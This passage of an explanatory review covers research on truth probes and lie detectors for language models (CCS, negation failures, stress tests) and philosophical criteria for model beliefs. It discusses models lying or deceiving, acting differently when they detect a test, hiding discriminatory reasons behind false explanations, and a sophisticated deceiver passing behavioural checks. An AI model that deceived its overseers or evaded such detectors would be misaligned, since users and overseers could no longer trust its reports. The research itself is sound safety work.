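Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved more generally that arbitrary features can satisfy the CCS conditions. Any rule that gives 1 to one member of each pair and 0 to the other has a loss of exactly zero. In their experiments, methods of this kind picked out whichever feature was most prominent in the activations. The precaution that Burns and colleagues took is meant to remove the most prominent difference between the two members of a pair, which is the wording. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the next most prominent difference may not be knowledge.

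Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, give another reason to question the consistency condition. They trained probes to find one direction in the activations for "true" and another for "false", and the two were not exact opposites. If that is right, a sentence can score low on both, and a method that forces every pair towards one true and one false answer may attribute a view to the model where it has none.

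### Why the outputs are not credences

Suppose a CCS probe returns 0.6 and 0.4 for a pair, and these match the language model's own credences. The loss is 0.4² = 0.16. Returning 0.99 and 0.01 would cut it to 0.0001, so training pushes the probe towards 0 and 1 whatever the model's credences are. The CCS loss is therefore not a strictly proper scoring rule. Levinstein and Herrmann say the probe can at best show which of two sentences the model accepts, but not how confident it is.

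Training on labels with a strictly proper rule removes that distortion but leaves another problem, since the rule rewards the probe, not the language model, for accuracy. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a man who forecasts share prices using tips from an uncle who is always wrong. He reverses each tip and does very well. His forecasts depend entirely on what his uncle says, but they are not his uncle's opinions, and his uncle doesn't act on them. A probe's probabilities can likewise be accurate without being the model's own.

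They suggested training probes on questions of chance as well as fact. A researcher could describe an urn with six yellow balls and four purple ones, then label the statement "The ball drawn is purple" with a probability of 0.4. That would show how a probe behaves when the model ought to be uncertain.

### Solving the problem of negation

The failure on negated sentences can be fixed. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, traced it to two signals in the activations. One marks whether a sentence is true, and the other also depends on truth but flips sign when the sentence contains a negation.

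A simplified case shows how this can make a probe fail. Suppose the general signal is +1 for true sentences and −1 for false ones, and the other signal is the same for affirmative sentences but reversed for negated ones. Both signals separate true from false affirmative sentences equally well, so a probe trained only on those sentences adds the two signals. A true affirmative sentence then scores 2 and a false one −2, but every negated sentence scores 0, so the probe can't tell true negated sentences from false ones. If the reversing signal is stronger, say 1.5, a true negated sentence scores 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and a false one scores 0.5. The probe then does worse than chance, as the 2023 probes did.

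Training on both kinds of sentence lets a researcher separate the signals and keep the general one. Bürger and colleagues reported that their probe was about 94 per cent accurate, both on simple statements and on lies that a model told in more realistic scenarios. According to Bürger's online summary of *Truth is Universal*, a standard probe was 79 per cent accurate on those scenarios and CCS was 73 per cent accurate.

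In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found that the result depends on the layer. They trained probes on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" in a version of Llama with 32 layers. In layers 4 to 10, the probes classified similar sentences almost perfectly but got nearly all negated ones wrong. In the middle layers, the general signal was stronger and the probes no longer failed on negated sentences. Bürger and colleagues had worked at layer 12, where the two signals are about equally strong, so their pair of signals may describe one stage of processing and not the whole model.

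Commenters on Levinstein and Herrmann's post had advised them to try the middle layers, and this result suggests the advice was good. But it doesn't fully explain the 2023 failure, which occurred in the last nine layers of LLaMA 30b, not the early ones. The sentences may be part of the reason, since scientific facts vary much more in form than statements about where cities are.

Researchers now use these probes as ordinary tools. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted a general truth direction to one model, using only sentences about cities and Spanish–English translations and their negations, then applied it unchanged to 15 models. On new statements, its AUC ranged from 0.94 to 1.00. AUC is the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. These scores are good enough for comparing groups of statements, but the probe is less reliable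 for judging single ones. When the threshold let only 1 per cent of false statements pass as true, the probe typically recognised half of the true ones.

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared probes by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark with a predictor that used only the words, to test whether such probes still respond to wording. After training on sentences saying that one number is larger or smaller than another, the wording-based predictor scored 0.49 on Spanish–English translations, while the probes scored 0.97. So the probes had picked up much more than surface form. But when they were trained only on "larger than" sentences and tested on "smaller than" ones, the probe for the smaller language model scored 0.07 and the one for the larger model scored 0.55. Negation was one case of a wider problem with sentences that reverse a familiar pattern.

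### How far the newer probes reach

The newer probes work best on single, simple facts. Poulis and colleagues tried sentences that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUC of 0.57 on these, compared with 0.82 for one trained on the longer lists. The activations therefore contained some of the answer, but not in a form the first probe could read. Probes also did poorly on sums with several steps. This is weaker evidence against probing, because Poulis and colleagues didn't check whether the models could do the sums, and a probe can't read an answer the model never computed.

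Probes can also fail on conversations. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, found that probes transferred well between short conversations ending in a lie but poorly to longer ones. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on one kind of truth at a time: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Each probe worked well on the other kinds, but hardly better than chance when a model changed its answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on all of them. So a general truth signal may exist even when a probe fails to transfer, because the probe's training data may have been too narrow to isolate it. However, pushing the model's activations along the direction found by the combined probe made the model's answers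 slightly worse, which suggests that the model may not rely on that direction.

The closest test of Levinstein and Herrmann's argument about labelled data is *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), by von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, including Bürger. They tested eight earlier probes on data in which a property that usually accompanies truth accompanies falsehood instead. In one test, the correct answer breaks a formatting instruction and the wrong answer follows it. A probe trained on plain true and false sentences, including negated ones, had an AUC of 0.07 in Llama 3.3 70B. It nearly always ranked the wrong answer above the correct one, a failure that its results on facts about cities did not reveal.

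Von Klinski and colleagues then added training examples in which the instructions demand a false answer. The new probe scored perfectly on the formatting test, as expected, since they had designed its training for that purpose. It also scored about 0.98 when models played characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, although it had never trained on such characters. This is real progress, but they expect that many more misleading properties are still undiscovered. Bürger had similarly conceded that his own probe's truth direction could be a mixture of other features.

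The argument from labelled data therefore still applies to every probe trained this way, but it is weaker than it was in 2023 because each new kind of test rules out some rival properties. Neither "true and contains no negation" nor a simple pattern of words is still a serious candidate for what the best probes detect. "What most experts accept" is much harder to rule out, because researchers rely on experts for their labels.

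Two evaluations give reasons for caution about using these methods to catch lies. In *Did you lie?*, a UK AI Security Institute study, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) concluded that current lie detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what models believe. In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) found that truth probes catch lies better than they catch deception that involves no false statement.

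When a model plays a role, more data can't settle which of its states is its own belief. A model playing a flat-earther may represent both what the character accepts and what the model would say as an ordinary assistant. Farquhar and colleagues predicted in 2023 that later methods that use no labels would still have trouble telling a model's knowledge from a simulated character's. Von Klinski and colleagues counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model consistently says as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. This is sensible for safety, since a falsehood can harm users whichever character the model is playing. But the labels then depend on an assumption about which state is the model's own belief, so the probe's success can't be evidence for that assumption.

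## What would count as a belief, and do language models have any?

A probe can find a model's beliefs only if the model has some, and some critics think the way language models work rules this out. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), described a language model as a system that strings words together according to how they combine in its training data, without any reference to meaning. Murray Shanahan, in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), argued that a basic model has no beliefs in the full sense because all it does is predict which words come next. He thought that saying the model "knows" Burundi is south of Rwanda is a figure of speech, just as it would be if said of Wikipedia.

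Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this argument confuses a system's goal with the means of reaching it. An investor may care only about profit, but she will probably earn more if she has accurate beliefs about the firms she invests in. Likewise, a language model trained only to predict the next word may predict better if it keeps track of what is true.

This shows only that a language model could have beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann say that whether any does is largely an empirical question. They cite evolutionary models of environments in which an organism is no better off forming beliefs. Beliefs may be similarly unhelpful for predicting some text. To continue a post on a flat-earth forum, a model needs to predict what flat-earthers say, and knowing the actual shape of the earth is little help.

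A sceptic could also grant that a language model tracks something like truth but deny that it has any picture of the world. Levinstein and Herrmann leave this objection open and suggest how to investigate it. Someone predicting coin tosses may estimate the coin's bias, which she never observes, and base her predictions on that estimate. Researchers could find out which unobserved quantities a language model uses in this way, then ask whether they amount to a picture of the world.

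### Four criteria

Herrmann and Levinstein later proposed four criteria for a belief-like representation: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each to a greater or lesser degree. They chose the criteria to pick out representations that act like beliefs inside the model and also help people understand it. If nothing in a model comes close to meeting the criteria, they see little point in saying that the model has beliefs.

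Accuracy means being right about most questions that the model should be able to answer. If the state represents credences, they should do well under a strictly proper scoring rule. Herrmann and Levinstein want beliefs to help explain why models succeed, and true beliefs do that better than reasonable ones. They compare this criterion to Donald Davidson's principle of charity. To interpret a stranger who speaks an unknown language, you have to assume that she is right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining, before you can work out her views on monetary policy. Accuracy isn't enough, because the test uses settled facts, and a probe that detected what people commonly believe would do just as well on those. The test also reveals little about a model's false beliefs, which may matter more to users. They hope to study false beliefs once a method works for true ones.

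Coherence means that the credences fit together. A model should give the same credence to "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". The method of measurement should also work on combinations of sentences. If a probe returns 0.9 for "Paris is in France" and 0.8 for "Proust was a French author", the laws of probability require it to return between 0.7 and 0.8 for the two joined by "and". Without some coherence, researchers could not say what the model thinks. They can test for coherence without knowing the answers. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the credences in "even" and "odd" should add up to 1. However, the CCS experiments showed that many things besides belief are coherent.

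Uniformity means that the same method of decoding works across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein call this a pragmatic requirement. If a probe works on every subject where researchers can check it, they have some reason to trust it where they can't. The evidence in 2024 was mildly discouraging. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark had found that the direction in the activations that separates true from false statements about cities could differ between positive and negative phrasings. They had also found that probes worked better at later layers as sentences became more complex, perhaps because a model has to evaluate "A" and "B" before it can evaluate "A and B". Herrmann and Levinstein would still count a representation that moves between layers as uniform if researchers had a theory of where to look. The general truth signal that Bürger and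 colleagues isolated is more encouraging. But a state that tracked common belief on every subject would also be uniform, so uniformity alone doesn't show that a state tracks truth.

A model uses a state if it relies on it, as one relies on a belief, to decide what to write. If a nephew makes forecasts by reversing his uncle's bad share tips, the uncle does not use those forecasts. Changing them would not affect what the uncle buys, but changing his mind would.

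Researchers can run the same kind of test on a language model. Marks and Tegmark asked a model whether a statement was true or false, shifted its activations along the supposed truth direction, and measured how the probabilities of "True" and "False" changed. If an edit towards falsity makes the model worse at the task, that is evidence it was using the direction. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a more practical case, where a model advises someone who is going out in the rain and has an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple. If an edit makes the model treat "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false, it should stop recommending the umbrella and perhaps suggest the newspaper.

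The umbrella case would be stronger evidence, because a direction might affect whether a model prints "True" or "False" without affecting its advice. It is also harder to interpret. When researchers change a model's representation of "people" from plural to singular, they know that "is" should become more likely than "are". The effect of a changed belief is harder to predict because it depends on the model's goals. A model trying to inform and one trying to deceive would both benefit from true beliefs, but they would write different things. Use also isn't enough without the other criteria, because a model uses its representation of grammatical number too, and that isn't a belief.

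The philosopher Jacqueline Harding had earlier proposed three conditions for saying that a model represents a property such as grammatical number. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use them for its task, and they must be capable of being wrong. Herrmann and Levinstein match the first condition to accuracy and the second to their own criterion of use. They consider the third redundant for belief, since any state that marks sentences as true can mark a false one as true. Harding's conditions include no counterpart to their other two criteria, coherence and uniformity.

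### Representing the world and acting on it

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, and Levinstein ask the broader question of whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They first consider whether models represent the world, using five conditions from rival theories of representation. The conditions are that an internal state carries information about the world, influences what the system does, takes part in something like ordinary reasoning, has a structure that mirrors what it represents, and results from a selection process such as evolution. They think models meet all five, with training as the selection process.

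Their main example is Othello-GPT, a language model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Probes classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty from the model's activations, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. But the probes might have extracted the list of moves from the activations and computed the position themselves. So Li and colleagues edited the activations that seemed to represent the board, and the model's predictions of legal moves changed accordingly. The model also did equally well on games with an opening move left out of its training, so it hadn't just memorised games.

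Another experiment bears on the objection that Levinstein and Herrmann left open in 2023. Adam Shai and colleagues trained models on sequences generated by a process with hidden states. The models' activations encoded the probability of each state given the sequence so far. These states are hidden, like the coin's bias, but the sequences were artificial rather than ordinary text.

Goldstein and Levinstein also report contrary evidence. Othello-GPT may choose its moves using thousands of narrow rules rather than a few general ones, and models that learn "A is B" often fail to infer "B is A". They concede that even a robot vacuum cleaner may satisfy some of the five conditions to some degree. They still find the overall case for internal representations strong, and rightly, because the edits to Othello-GPT are hard to explain if the model had no representation of the board.

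Beliefs also require dispositions to act, and the case that language models have these is weaker. According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs and desires if they best explain its behaviour, regardless of its internal workings. According to representationalism, it must have internal states that play the right part in producing that behaviour. Instability is a problem for both views, because a slight change in the wording of a prompt can change what a model does, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing a single goal.

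Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies. Each conversation might create a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a good poem. There may then be no single answer to what ChatGPT believes. Or the model might have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and tell people different things without believing all of them. This second reply could explain away any inconsistency unless researchers had an independent way to check what the model believes.

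The behavioural evidence in Goldstein and Levinstein's 2024 preprint came mainly from economic games. In one, two players split a sum of money, and GPT-3 tended to offer more after it had been the one receiving offers. The version published in July 2026 adds a passage on coding agents, which break a goal into parts, write and debug code across many files, run tests, and try again when a plan fails. It is natural to say that such an agent believes something about the code and wants to meet the user's specification. The new version also cites research that traced computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that, when writing rhymed verse, the model activated candidate rhyming words before it wrote the line that led up to them.

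Goldstein and Levinstein give three reasons for caution about agents: users set the agents' goals, the agents start each session without memory of the last, and training gives them shallow tendencies that can conflict. The first two reasons are not very strong, because an employee who follows instructions still has beliefs about her job, and a person with amnesia has beliefs even if she later forgets them. The conflicting tendencies are a more serious problem. If an agent's behaviour depends on which tendency the prompt triggers, it may have no settled goals for its beliefs to serve. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude, as they did in 2024, that the question remains open.

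### Starting from behaviour

Goldstein and Levinstein expect representationalists to settle the matter more easily, because researchers have "perfect internal access" to language models. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) think researchers should instead first observe what models do in many different settings, then look inside them for the causes. They borrow an argument from neuroscience that nobody who studied an ostrich feather in isolation would discover that flight exists.

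Friedman and Duede's best argument against the four criteria concerns acceptance, which the philosopher Michael Bratman distinguished from belief. A builder may think that a job will take four weeks but accept six for planning, because a late finish would be expensive. If delays cost her nothing, she would plan for four, although her evidence and belief would be the same. They argue that acceptance could meet the criteria as well as belief could, since it also guides action, fits with other states and can concern any subject. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to vary the practical stakes while keeping the evidence fixed, and existing probes weren't designed to do that.

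This is a gap in the criteria, but a researcher could fill it by running a probe while varying the stakes and checking whether its output stays the same. Behavioural evidence has limits too. Friedman and Duede acknowledge that models' accounts of their own behaviour are often misleading and that models may act differently when they detect a test. They expect research on models' internals to supply some of the answer, but less than behaviour does.

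In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) developed a behavioural test that they say puts Herrmann and Levinstein's criterion of use into practice. They gave models descriptions of patients and asked for the probability of a condition. In a separate conversation, they gave the same description and asked the model to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. The four tasks covered heart disease and diabetes, using real patient data, and fever and crying in children, using probability models built by a paediatric expert. They tested GPT-5 (at two levels of reasoning), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on 200 cases per task, with five repetitions.

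If the stated probability is the belief behind the decision, it should reflect all the information the model has about the diagnosis. A model might give many patients a 30 per cent chance of heart disease, then diagnose some and clear others. If those it diagnoses are ill more often than those it clears, its decisions reflect information that the stated probability leaves out. All 16 pairings of model and task failed this test.

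Yamin and colleagues measured how much information the stated probabilities left out. They predicted who was ill from the stated probability alone, then added the model's decision and checked how far the squared error fell. It fell by 15 per cent on average for Llama and by about 5 or 6 per cent for the other three set-ups, so the better models' stated probabilities left out fairly little. For DeepSeek and GPT-5 at its lower level of reasoning, the margin of error included no improvement.

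A second test checked whether decisions shift in a consistent direction as the stated risk rises. They clearly did in nine of the 16 pairings. In six more, the results were compatible with no shift between some levels of risk, and in the last, Llama's decisions on fever shifted in the wrong direction. Neither test requires assumptions about how the model weighs a missed illness against a false alarm, which is an advantage when nobody knows a model's goals.

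Yamin and colleagues also checked whether the models' probabilities were consistent with one another. Suppose a model estimates that 40 per cent of a group of patients exercise, and that the risk of diabetes is 10 per cent for those who do and 20 per cent for those who don't. Its estimate for the whole group should then be 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 20 = 16 per cent. The models typically departed from this rule much more than a statistical baseline did. Those that did well on the decision tests didn't necessarily do well on this one, which is a reason to test both the coherence of a model's probabilities and their use in decisions.

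These results are about what models say, whereas Herrmann and Levinstein were concerned with internal states. A model that fails may still have a belief but report it badly. A model that passes acts just like a roughly rational agent with the stated belief, but Yamin and colleagues point out that a sophisticated deceiver could also pass.

### What agents change

Herrmann and Levinstein's 2024 premise that models do too little to reveal their beliefs no longer holds for agents that work on a task for hours. This matters most for testing whether a model uses what it represents. A researcher could edit the state that seems to represent "the tests have passed" in a coding agent, then watch whether the agent moves on to the next job or goes back to look for the bug. This would involve many connected decisions, rather than the single word in Marks and Tegmark's test. If the agent responded sensibly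 at each step, it would be much harder to argue that the edit had only changed its choice of words.

Coherence would also need to hold over time. Herrmann and Levinstein considered whether a model's beliefs should stay stable and change reasonably when it learns something, but they left this for later work. They expected the question to matter more for models with lasting memory. It already matters within a long task, since it is hard to say that an agent believes a test failed if it forgets the failure ten steps later.

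Interpretationism weakens the case for uniformity. Herrmann and Levinstein wanted a single method of decoding because they had few other ways to learn what a model believed. An interpretationist will say that an agent has certain beliefs if its behaviour makes sense only on that assumption, even if it stores them differently for each subject. Uniformity would still be useful to anyone building a lie detector. Accuracy is the least affected, since researchers still need questions with known answers.

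People are already deciding what to delegate to language models. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of a model that interviews job candidates and explains its recommendations. It might reject people because of their race or gender and give a different reason, and a reliable way to read its beliefs could help expose this. But they don't think trust always depends on such a method. Someone might reasonably rely on a system without being able to read its internal states if it gives dependable estimates of its own uncertainty. In February 2026 Levinstein gave a talk on when it is reasonable to delegate to an AI system while its mental states remain uncertain.
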